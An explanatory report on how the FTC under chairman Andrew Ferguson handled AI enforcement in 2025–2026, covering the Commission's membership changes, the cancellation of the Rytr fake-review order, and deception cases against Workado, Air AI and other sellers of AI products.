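# How the Ferguson-led FTC changed course on AI enforcement in 2025

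## The FTC's powers over AI and its record before 2025

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US government agency that enforces consumer protection and antitrust law across most of the economy. At full strength it has five commissioners, who vote on which companies to sue and which settlements to accept. The agency polices artificial intelligence mainly through a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress added to the FTC Act in 1938.

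In January 2025 President Donald Trump made Andrew Ferguson, a sitting Republican commissioner, chairman of the FTC. Under Ferguson the agency cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It also continued to sue companies that made false claims about AI products, and it opened a study of how companion chatbots, which talk with users like a friend or confidant, affect children. How much of this was a change of course depends on the agency's earlier record and its legal powers.

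### Section 5 and its two tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". That wording applies regardless of the technology involved, so the FTC can act against a company that sells an AI product, or uses one on its customers, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI statute. When the FTC announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, Lina Khan, the Democrat who chaired the agency before Ferguson, said that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." Banks, federal credit unions and common carriers such as telephone companies largely fall outside the agency's reach.

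Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a practice can meet one without meeting the other. The FTC (2025) sets out both in an overview of its powers, revised in July 2025.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC must also show that it is material, meaning that it bears on what the consumer decides to do. Suppose an app maker advertises that its AI identifies edible mushrooms as reliably as an expert, but the app regularly labels poisonous ones as edible. The advertisement is a representation that an ordinary buyer would believe and rely on when deciding to pay for the app. The FTC does not have to show that anyone fell ill. It does not always have to prove the claim false either, because companies must have evidence for a factual claim when they make it, a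 requirement called substantiation. An app maker that never ran any tests could therefore break the law even if the app later turns out to work.

To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. The FTC applied this test in December 2023 against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used AI facial recognition in its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had no reasonable safeguards against false matches, and that employees acting on those matches harmed innocent customers by following and accusing them. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that most of them did not know about, and in the FTC's view the benefit of catching thieves did not justify running it without those safeguards.

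Rite Aid had not promised its shoppers anything about its cameras, so the FTC would have had little basis for a deception claim. In AI cases, the FTC can use unfairness to challenge what a product does, whereas deception mostly covers what the company tells people about it. Unfairness is also more open to dispute, because commissioners have to estimate an injury and weigh it against benefits, and for a new technology both estimates can be close to guesswork.

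### From investigation to order

FTC investigations are generally not public. According to the FTC's overview, consumer protection staff gather evidence with a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena but can also require written answers. The recipient may ask the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

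Once the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint, whose allegations are unproven at this stage. If the company contests the complaint, it gets a trial before an administrative law judge, then an appeal to the commissioners, then review by a federal appeals court. If it settles, it signs a consent agreement, usually without admitting liability, and gives up its right to court review. The Commission publishes the agreement for 30 days of public comment and then decides whether to make the consent order final.

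An ordinary first violation of Section 5 carries no fine, but once an order is final, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation of it. If the FTC sets aside (cancels) a final order, the company no longer faces these penalties and may do what the order prohibited, as long as it follows the general law.

Consent orders have limited legal effect on companies that are not party to them. The FTC can use an earlier case to seek penalties from a company that was not part of it, but only if the decision followed a litigated proceeding and the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful. A consent order is a settlement, so it does not meet the first condition. Lawyers still read consent orders closely as a guide to what the agency will tolerate.

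The FTC can also bypass its in-house process and ask a federal judge for an injunction, which is the faster route against a scheme that is still taking people's money. If a specific rule applies, the agency can add charges under it, which may bring civil penalties that a Section 5 charge alone would not.

In a 6(b) study, named for Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency orders companies to answer written questions about their business and conduct. It can do this for broad research, without a specific law enforcement purpose or any suspicion that a recipient has broken the law. The orders are compulsory, and a company that ignores one can owe a daily penalty after a notice of default and a 30-day grace period. A study usually leads to a public report, such as the FTC's 2016 report on firms that buy patents in order to assert them, but does not by itself require the companies to change anything.

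### Operation AI Comply

The best baseline for Ferguson's chairmanship is Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that Khan's FTC announced in September 2024. The commission then had all five members, three Democrats and two Republicans, one of whom was Ferguson. The votes below come from the FTC's announcement.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Vote | Ferguson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the output matched a human lawyer's | 5-0 | For, with his own concurring statement |
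| Ascend Ecom | It falsely promised thousands of dollars a month from online stores built with AI tools | 5-0 | For |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It promised large incomes from "AI-powered" stores and had no evidence for them | 5-0 | For |
| FBA Machine | It falsely guaranteed income from online stores that used AI software | 5-0 | For |
| Rytr | It gave subscribers a tool for generating false consumer reviews | 3-2 | Against |

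The three online-store cases concerned what the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*, called "fairly standard money-making schemes" with AI claims added. Commissioners of either party would probably have supported them. Ascend's operators charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open stores on sites like Amazon and Walmart, and the FTC put the total loss at $25 million or more. FBA Machine, which the agency had already sued in June 2024, cost its customers more than $15.9 million. Its owner had earlier run the business as Passive Scaling, and by the FTC's account he changed the name after customers demanded refunds and sued. The FTC took all three businesses to federal court, where judges temporarily halted them and put receivers in control. According to LexBlog's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI Enabled Products* (2024),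 the FTC also used two other laws against Ecommerce Empire Builders: the Business Opportunity Rule, which covers sellers of money-making ventures, and a statute that protects customers' right to post honest reviews.

The DoNotPay case is more informative because the company sold an actual AI product to people who wanted legal help. It said its service would let customers "sue for assault without a lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the chatbot performed to the standard of a human lawyer and had not employed any attorneys. DoNotPay also sold a service that checked small-business websites for hundreds of possible legal violations using only the customer's email address. The agency alleged that this service did not work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming that it could replace a professional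 service unless it had evidence. Ferguson voted for this substantiation case.

In its case against Rytr, the FTC relied mainly on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. It also charged Rytr with unfairness. Ferguson and his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak dissented, and both objected that the harm was speculative, as the law firm Perkins Coie reported in *Operation AI Comply*.

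The FTC brought two more cases over claims about AI in Khan's last months. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools and other venues, of misrepresenting how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. In December it brought a deception case against IntelliVision for advertising its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence.

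Most of the AI cases Ferguson inherited were deception cases, and he had backed all four of the Operation AI Comply cases in which the FTC accused a company of misleading its own customers. His record on unfairness is much shorter. He joined the Commission in April 2024, too late to vote on the Rite Aid case. In Operation AI Comply, the agency announced an unfairness charge only against Rytr, and it paired that charge with another, more contested theory, so his vote doesn't show which of the two he objected to more.

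### Who sat on the Commission

By law, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to the same party. President Joe Biden appointed Ferguson and Holyoak to the Republican seats, and they took office within days of each other in spring 2024, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025). Trump named Ferguson chairman on his first day back in office, which did not require Senate confirmation because Ferguson was already a commissioner. Khan resigned a few weeks later, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats.

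In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Ferguson and Holyoak were briefly the only members, until a third Republican, Mark Meador, joined them.

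Slaughter and Bedoya sued. Bedoya then formally resigned, and Slaughter continued the case alone. A federal judge ruled for her in July 2025, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same protection for an FTC commissioner whom Franklin Roosevelt fired. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it in September, so Slaughter remained out of office while the case continued. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence" (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*).

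On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the removal protection for FTC commissioners and overrule what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them under about 80 statutes exercises executive power, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power for him. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, the ruling left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

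By December 2025 the Commission had shrunk again, to Ferguson and Meador, both Republicans. Holyoak had left to become interim US attorney for Utah, and her last day was November 17 (FTC, 2025). The two remaining members could still act because two commissioners make a quorum under the agency's rules, as the law firm Reed Smith explained in *And Then There Were Two*.

Holyoak's seat was still empty a year later. Trump's first choice, the car-mat manufacturer David MacNeil, withdrew in November 2026 after waiting months for Senate confirmation, as Dayen (2026) reported in *Former Subprime Auto Lender Tapped for FTC*. Trump then nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau and would be the third Republican on the Commission. His Senate hearing was set for December 1, 2026, according to Godoy (2026) in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*.

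This changes how to read the vote counts. A 5-0 vote in 2024 meant that Khan and Ferguson, who disagreed about a good deal, agreed on that case. From late March 2025, no Democrat was left to vote no or publish a dissent. After November 2025, the commission had only two members, and a motion fails if they split one to one. Any action the agency takes therefore has both votes behind it unless one member sits out, so a 2-0 vote from this period is very weak evidence that a decision was uncontroversial.

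## The AI Action Plan and the cancelled Rytr order

The White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for speeding up AI development in the United States, on July 23, 2025. Two sentences in it concern the FTC. One calls for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to ensure that none advances "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The other calls for a review of all the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, with a view to changing or cancelling any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The White House did not define that phrase alongside either recommendation. Both appear under "Recommended Policy Actions" in the text archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), although the FTC later described the second as a requirement.

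The plan came out of Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for keeping the country dominant in AI. It does not mention the FTC. It told officials to look for obstacles among the actions agencies had taken under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the FTC had brought its case against Rytr under the FTC Act.

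Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) counted more than a dozen orders and injunctions due for review. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Biden, predicted "a free-for-all for the most connected companies". He thought the plan's wording was vague enough for the FTC to reopen privacy and data security orders too. The chief executive of SpyFone, a defunct spyware company, had already cited Trump's deregulation in trying to reopen his own order.

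### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a general writing service. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it offered 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots, and charged $29 a month for unlimited output. It earned $3.8 million in revenue between June 2022 and May 2023. From April 2021, one of the use cases was "Testimonial & Review". The user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed a product name or a few keywords, and got up to three reviews to copy.

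The FTC's main objection was that these reviews contained details the user had never supplied. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool produced a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another asked for a review of a roof inspection and got one in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them.

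According to the complaint, 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 reviews each, 114 generated more than 1,000 and 630 generated more than 100. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or more than 1,200 a day. Another generated over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

The FTC based both its means and instrumentalities charge and its unfairness charge on these facts. For the unfairness charge, it also alleged that the review tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

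Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The consent order, final on December 16, 2024, barred the company from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials. The ban was to last 20 years, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Rytr could keep selling its other tools. It had already withdrawn the review feature by the time the FTC announced the case.

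Ferguson and Holyoak made different arguments against the case in their dissents. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, addressed the means-and-instrumentalities theory. He traced it to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Court held that the company had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

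Since then, Ferguson argued, the theory had traditionally covered suppliers of products that were deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries, and suppliers that passed misleading sales material down a supply chain. If a product had both lawful and unlawful uses, he said, the FTC had to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do with it. Without that limit, he wrote, the theory would cover the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He added that such a broad theory threatened free speech, since the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review in it.

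Ferguson also conceded that he "might agree" with bringing the case if Rytr's tool had no more than trivial legitimate uses. But he saw no evidence of that, and thought it obvious that people could use the tool to draft honest reviews.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, addressed unfairness, arguing mainly that the FTC had not shown that anyone posted any of the reviews. She saw them as drafts. A dog owner who read the invented line about shedding might remember that her own dog's shedding had got worse, and write that instead. Holyoak argued that the FTC gave such benefits no weight in its complaint, and that the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law. She conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume output seemed "likely to have been fake if used".

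### The order of December 22, 2025

Ferguson and Meador, by then the only commissioners, voted 2-0 to cancel the consent order. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission reopen a final order if facts or law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners relied on the public interest alone, which the courts leave largely to the Commission's discretion.

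Ordinarily, the FTC must send the company an order to show cause, which explains the proposed change, and allow 30 days for an answer. Rytr consented to the cancellation and waived those rights, so the FTC could act immediately. The procedure was still unusual because the company usually files the request. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

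The commissioners then asked whether the 2024 complaint described a violation at all. They wrote that the courts and the Commission had recognised means and instrumentalities liability in "at least three situations", and found all three missing:

1. **A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on consumers.** The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created such material, only that customers might have used its tool to do so.
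2. **A supplier sells an inherently deceptive product or service.** The commissioners found that Rytr's tool had a legitimate use, which was to produce a first draft that the user could edit.
3. **A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.** Rytr's records showed that some users had generated thousands of reviews. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using them to deceive people, or even that anyone had published them.

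The second finding rests on a generous reading of the complaint. The commissioners wrote that the complaint "itself acknowledges" the editable first draft, and cited its seventh paragraph. But that paragraph, a single sentence, describes a service that generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort" and does not mention editing. The commissioners also seem to have adopted a stricter standard for bringing such cases since 2024, when Ferguson left room for a case against a tool with only trivial legitimate uses. In the 2025 order, he and Meador called it "plainly wrong" to treat a product as inherently deceptive when it has a legitimate use, and did not ask how large that use is.

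On unfairness, the commissioners found that the complaint failed to show that the tool had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any harm outweighed the benefits. They objected that the 2024 majority had asserted, without "any empirical or even qualitative evidence", that the tool lacked legitimate uses. Their own claim about benefits was just as general. They said that consumers gain from new tools and that almost all tools have legal and illegal uses.

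The table applies the FTC's 2025 reasoning to Rytr, as the FTC described it in 2024, and to two invented companies. StarMill advertises a tool for writing fake five-star reviews. PlainDraft sells an ordinary writing assistant, but it continues to serve a moving company that has told PlainDraft's support desk it posts the output online under made-up names.

| Seller | Supplies deceptive marketing material? | Inherently deceptive product? | Knows or has reason to know? |
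| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rytr as pleaded | No, the customer produces the review | No, a user could edit the draft into an honest review | No, the complaint alleges volume but not knowledge |
| StarMill | Arguable, since its software writes the fakes | Probably, if the tool has no real honest use | Yes, its own advertising describes the deception |
| PlainDraft | No | No | Yes, for the moving company |

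PlainDraft's software could be identical to Rytr's, and the only difference might be one message to a support desk. The FTC can therefore still use the theory against AI tools, but it needs evidence of what the seller knew. That gives sellers some incentive not to look at what their customers do. Its strength depends on what "reason to know" means in practice, and the commissioners did not explain why 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month did not meet that standard.

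### What the plan added to the 2024 dissents

Most of the legal reasoning for cancelling the order was already in the dissents. Reed Smith found the unfairness argument "more or less the same" and the treatment of means and instrumentalities more detailed. The commissioners repeated Ferguson's list of pencils, paper and printers but left out his free speech argument.

The burden on innovation was supposed to be the new reason for cancelling the order, but the commissioners inferred it from their view that Rytr had not violated Section 5. They reasoned that the order therefore did nothing for consumers, and that an order with no benefit unduly burdens innovation. They offered no separate evidence of a burden, such as lost sales or an abandoned product. The burden on Rytr was probably small, since the ban covered one of 43 use cases and the company had already withdrawn it. Holyoak had argued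 more persuasively in 2024 that other developers read settlements and may drop useful products for fear that the FTC will pursue them next.

If the burden follows automatically from the lack of a violation, the plan added nothing to the legal argument. The FTC could have cancelled the order on public interest grounds without it, and Ferguson had already written in 2024 that the case was not in the public interest. In practice, though, the plan made the agency review its old orders and gave Ferguson a presidential policy to cite for an unusual step. He had led a Republican majority since the spring of 2025 but did not cancel the order until five months after the plan came out, so the plan may well have affected whether or when he acted.

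This reasoning would also make the review quite narrow. The FTC would change or cancel an order only if the current commissioners believed that the original complaint failed to describe a violation. A company that did mislead its customers could not get relief just because its order was expensive to follow. However, the FTC has not committed to that limit, and it still has not defined "unduly burden".

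### The case for the original complaint

The strongest defence of the 2024 case is about Rytr's design. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, pointed out in a comment to the FTC that users could enter just a product name, with nothing about their own experience, and the software would make up the rest. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that this design made misleading reviews by far the most likely use.

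The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group TechNet had objected that the FTC was punishing a company for what others might do with its service. In its replies, the FTC (2024) pointed to the minimal input the service required and the huge volumes of reviews it generated. The agency described the case as "narrowly focused on the facts" and denied that offering a review generator was itself unlawful. Unfairness also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so the lack of a posted review did not rule out a violation.

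Holyoak wrote that the Commission had no evidence that anyone had posted even one of the generated reviews. This was a serious gap, because the FTC had the text of at least some of them and its staff could have searched public online reviews for matches. On the published record, the unfairness charge looks stronger than the FTC judged it to be in its 2025 order, because it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate 83,000 reviews. The means and instrumentalities charge looks weaker, because the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew what its customers were doing.

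No court has decided either point. In 2024, Holyoak complained that the FTC was using settlements to advance theories that a judge would probably reject. No judge reviewed the reversal either, because Rytr agreed to that too.

The FTC could have modified the Rytr order instead of cancelling it, since the plan allowed either. In 2024, the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups had suggested requiring Rytr to restrict prompts clearly written for bulk review generation, but the FTC declined because it considered the outright ban sufficient. Replacing the ban with a limit on bulk output would have dealt with the worst abuse and kept the drafting aid that Holyoak wanted to protect.

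One of those groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had criticised the FTC directive before the agency used it, warning in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that a broad reading would put business interests ahead of consumer protection. Consumer Reports feared that the wording could give developers "free rein" to create harmful products.

When the FTC announced the reversal, its consumer protection chief, Mufarrige, said that the law does not allow the agency to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or lie about what their AI can do, and in the order it cited the DoNotPay case as an example.

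The reversal did not change the FTC's separate 2024 rule against fake reviews, so a business that posts invented reviews is still breaking the law, even if it used AI to write them. About half an hour after announcing the Rytr decision, the FTC said it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of that rule, according to Reed Smith.

### How far the review has gone

The law firm Mintz's *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?*, written soon after the plan came out, raised the possibility that the FTC would roll back Operation AI Comply and weaken or void its AI consent decrees. By February 2026, the FTC had cancelled only the Rytr order. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) described Rytr as the first action under the directive, and the firm was still watching for others.

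*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a law firm's survey from August 2026, also lists no cancelled AI order other than Rytr. The survey is not exhaustive, so there could be others, but it would probably have included a second cancellation. It also lists a settlement with FBA Machine, one of the online-store businesses that Khan's FTC had sued, so the agency continued at least that inherited case to a settlement. Cancelling the Rytr order fits the narrow reading of the review, since Rytr was the only Operation AI Comply case that Ferguson had voted against.

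The review of investigations is much harder to check, because the FTC rarely discloses them. In one matter that did become public, Khan's FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department in January 2025, alleging that Snapchat's My AI chatbot harmed children. Ferguson voted against the referral. Bloomberg Law reported that the department's time to sue, settle or send the case back ran out in March 2025, and that neither Snap nor the FTC would comment. The deadline passed four months before the plan was released, so the plan cannot have been the reason.

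The FTC has also removed some of its earlier AI posts. Gizmodo reported that Wired had found at least three blog posts by Khan's staff missing from the agency's website after removals in August and September 2025. Two of them, "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" and "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI", were about risks to consumers. The third argued for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The AI Action Plan also favours these models, so disagreement with the plan probably doesn't explain that deletion. The FTC gave no reason for the removals, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*.

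Deleting the blog posts didn't change companies' legal duties, because blog posts aren't binding. The FTC was more open in September 2026, when it withdrew a 2021 policy statement on health apps and data breaches. It published a short notice that called the statement "obsolete" and cited a different executive order, on unnecessary rules, according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026).

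The agency has not replaced Khan's guidance with binding AI rules. In early 2026, Mufarrige said there was no appetite for such rules in its rulemaking pipeline, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs* and the National Law Review. But in July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement that would treat it as deception when AI companies secretly steer their systems' answers away from accuracy. Branch (2026) observed in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the statement closely follows the AI Action Plan.

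## The deception cases that continued

Under Ferguson, the FTC has kept bringing the kind of AI case he voted for in 2024, in which a company misleads its own customers about what its product does. Ferguson has said the agency should enforce existing law against conduct that involves AI "no differently than when it does not", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*.

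In a deception case, FTC staff first work out what a reasonable buyer would take the advertisement to promise. They then ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim, and compare the promise with how the product performed. Because companies must have evidence for a claim before they make it, the FTC can win by showing that the evidence was inadequate, without proving the claim false. The FTC and the company usually agree on a remedy in a settlement.

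### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, offered the AI Content Detector, which highlighted each sentence of a text in red, orange or green depending on how likely it was that AI had written it. A limited version was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado advertised the detector as 98.3 percent accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems. It also said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

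Workado had some evidence for its accuracy claim, but it came from tests on academic writing. According to the FTC's complaint, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3 percent figure from the students' results and never tested the detector on the marketing copy its customers usually submitted.

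The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, and those results were online too. Its best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written text.

Accuracy is the share of all text, human and AI, that the detector classifies correctly, whereas the 53.2 percent covers AI-written text only. The FTC mixed up the two when it announced the case, giving 53 percent as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content. Its consumer protection chief, Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss" (FTC, April 2025). A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of all human writing, and the detector probably flagged much less. The table shows what the two figures would imply if they came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, though the FTC did not say whether they did.

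| | Flagged as AI | Passed as human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 AI-written texts | 53 | 47 |
| 100 human-written texts | 4 | 96 |

In this example, the detector is right about 149 of the 200 texts, or 74.5 percent. An editor could put some trust in a flag, since 53 of the 57 flagged texts are AI-written. A pass would be much less useful, because about a third of the texts that pass are also AI-written. The coin-toss comparison does fit a marketer who runs AI-written copy through the detector to see whether it sounds robotic, because the detector misses nearly half of such copy. The FTC made the comparison for this use in its complaint and applied it to the whole product only in its announcement. All of these rates are below 98 percent.

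### When the Workado case began and what the order requires

The FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025 and issued the final order on August 21, 2025, both by 3-0 votes. It has not disclosed when the investigation began, but most of the work almost certainly took place under Khan. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* is dated January 22, 2024, but the year is probably an error for 2025, since the complaint covers sales up to August 2024. If so, the agreement is dated two days after Ferguson became chairman. The file number, 232-3092, also suggests that the investigation began under Khan, because the first two digits normally give the fiscal year in which the FTC opened a matter, in this case the year ending in September 2023.

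The FTC issued its final order against Workado a month after the AI Action Plan called for a review of investigations begun under Biden. Either the case passed that review or the FTC finished it without waiting for the review.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may not make any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has competent and reliable evidence for it each time it makes the claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* took this to mean that the company must test again as new AI models appear. That reading is sensible because the order requires timely evidence, and a detector tuned to one generation of chatbots may miss text from the next.

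The company must also keep its test data and records of how it tested, including the steps it took to keep training data out of the tests. The records must also explain why the company thinks the test data suits the way customers will use the product, a requirement that would have exposed the original problem.

Workado had 180 days to email its subscribers a notice written by the FTC. People who used only the free version do not get one. The notice states that, according to the FTC, the company "didn't have proof" for the 98 percent claim, and it ends with the hope that customers will keep using the tool to improve their writing.

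The order does not require a notice on Workado's website, although the FTC told the public that it would. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed order nor the final one contains that duty. Both still refer to a "Public Statement" provision that isn't there, so the FTC probably cut it late and missed the cross-reference. When the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for disclosure on the website, the FTC replied that the existing terms were enough.

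The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost Workado up to $53,088. The company must file compliance reports for the first few years, but it does not have to pay anything or refund its customers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) supported the settlement but argued that Workado should have to submit its detector to independent testing, because ordinary buyers cannot test an AI product's accuracy themselves. It also asked the FTC to call the conduct unfair as well as deceptive. The FTC declined both requests. It said that independent tests could count as evidence under the order but that it would not require them, and that the existing allegations fit the conduct.

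### Air AI

On August 25, 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, five related companies and their three owners in federal court in Arizona. The agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that they had taken roughly $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses since February 2023. Air AI's two main products were an "Access Card", which bundled business coaching and software for $15,000 to $30,000, and a licence to use the company's "conversational AI" and resell it to other businesses, which cost up to $100,000.

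Air AI said its AI could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes, remember everything and do "the entire job of a full time agent". The FTC alleged that some Access Card buyers never received the AI. For others, it often failed to place calls, schedule appointments or take down email addresses, and buyers had to write scripted answers to every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company, but gave up on presenting it because the AI read private instructions aloud, hung up on people and invented answers.

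Air AI made even larger promises about money. In a sales video, it claimed that a licence holder who brought in one client with 12,000 AI agents would earn $1 million a month. In one contract, it guaranteed that an Access Card buyer would bring in at least double the card's price within six months or get a full refund. According to the FTC, most buyers made nothing and Air AI very rarely paid the refunds. In August 2024 one owner told several customers by email that the company was "completely out of cash", but it kept selling licences.

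The FTC said when it announced the suit that customers had lost as much as $250,000, but in the complaint it put the maximum loss at $100,000, which was also the top price of a licence.

Most of the legal case did not depend on AI. The FTC brought four counts:

1. **Earnings.** Air AI falsely promised buyers substantial income, in violation of Section 5.
2. **Refunds.** It falsely promised them their money back, also in violation of Section 5.
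3. **Telemarketing.** It broke the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which bans false statements about a product's performance, refund terms or likely profit. This count covered only the Access Card.
4. **Business opportunity.** It broke the Business Opportunity Rule when selling licences. Under that rule, a seller must give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay, and must support any earnings claims in writing. Air AI did neither, according to the FTC.

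Only the telemarketing count covered the AI's performance, and it also covered refunds and earnings. Air AI would have broken the law by withholding refunds and disclosure documents even if its software had worked perfectly. The AI claims still helped the fraud by making the income promises believable, since a tool better and cheaper than a human sales team ought to be easy to resell. The tool's failures were also a major reason many licence holders could not sell it to anyone.

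Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC cannot get refunds directly from a federal court for a Section 5 violation alone, but it can seek them when a company breaks one of the two rules.

The FTC announced the settlement on March 24, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities*. The proposed order included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the defendants could not pay. The remaining amount is about a quarter of a cent for every dollar they allegedly took. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities.

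### FBA Machine, Click Profit and "Active Listening"

In July 2025, Ferguson's FTC settled the case it had inherited against FBA Machine, one of the online-store businesses targeted in Operation AI Comply. The owner accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended. He also had to hand over several financial accounts and the proceeds of a property sale to fund refunds.

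Click Profit similarly promised passive income from AI technology. The law firm Benesch (2025) grouped the Click Profit and Workado cases together as new ones that followed the same pattern as the 2024 cases.

In the "Active Listening" cases, Cox Media Group, a large media company, and two small marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told advertisers that their AI could listen to conversations near people's smart devices and use them to target local ads. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists that the companies had bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. The companies also claimed that the people they targeted had opted in, when those people had only accepted the terms of service of various apps. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without proper consent would itself have violated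 Section 5.

The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total, $880,000 of it from Cox, to compensate Cox's customers. The orders became final on August 26, 2026, and last 20 years, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. The cases' file numbers begin with 24, so the investigations probably started under Khan, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

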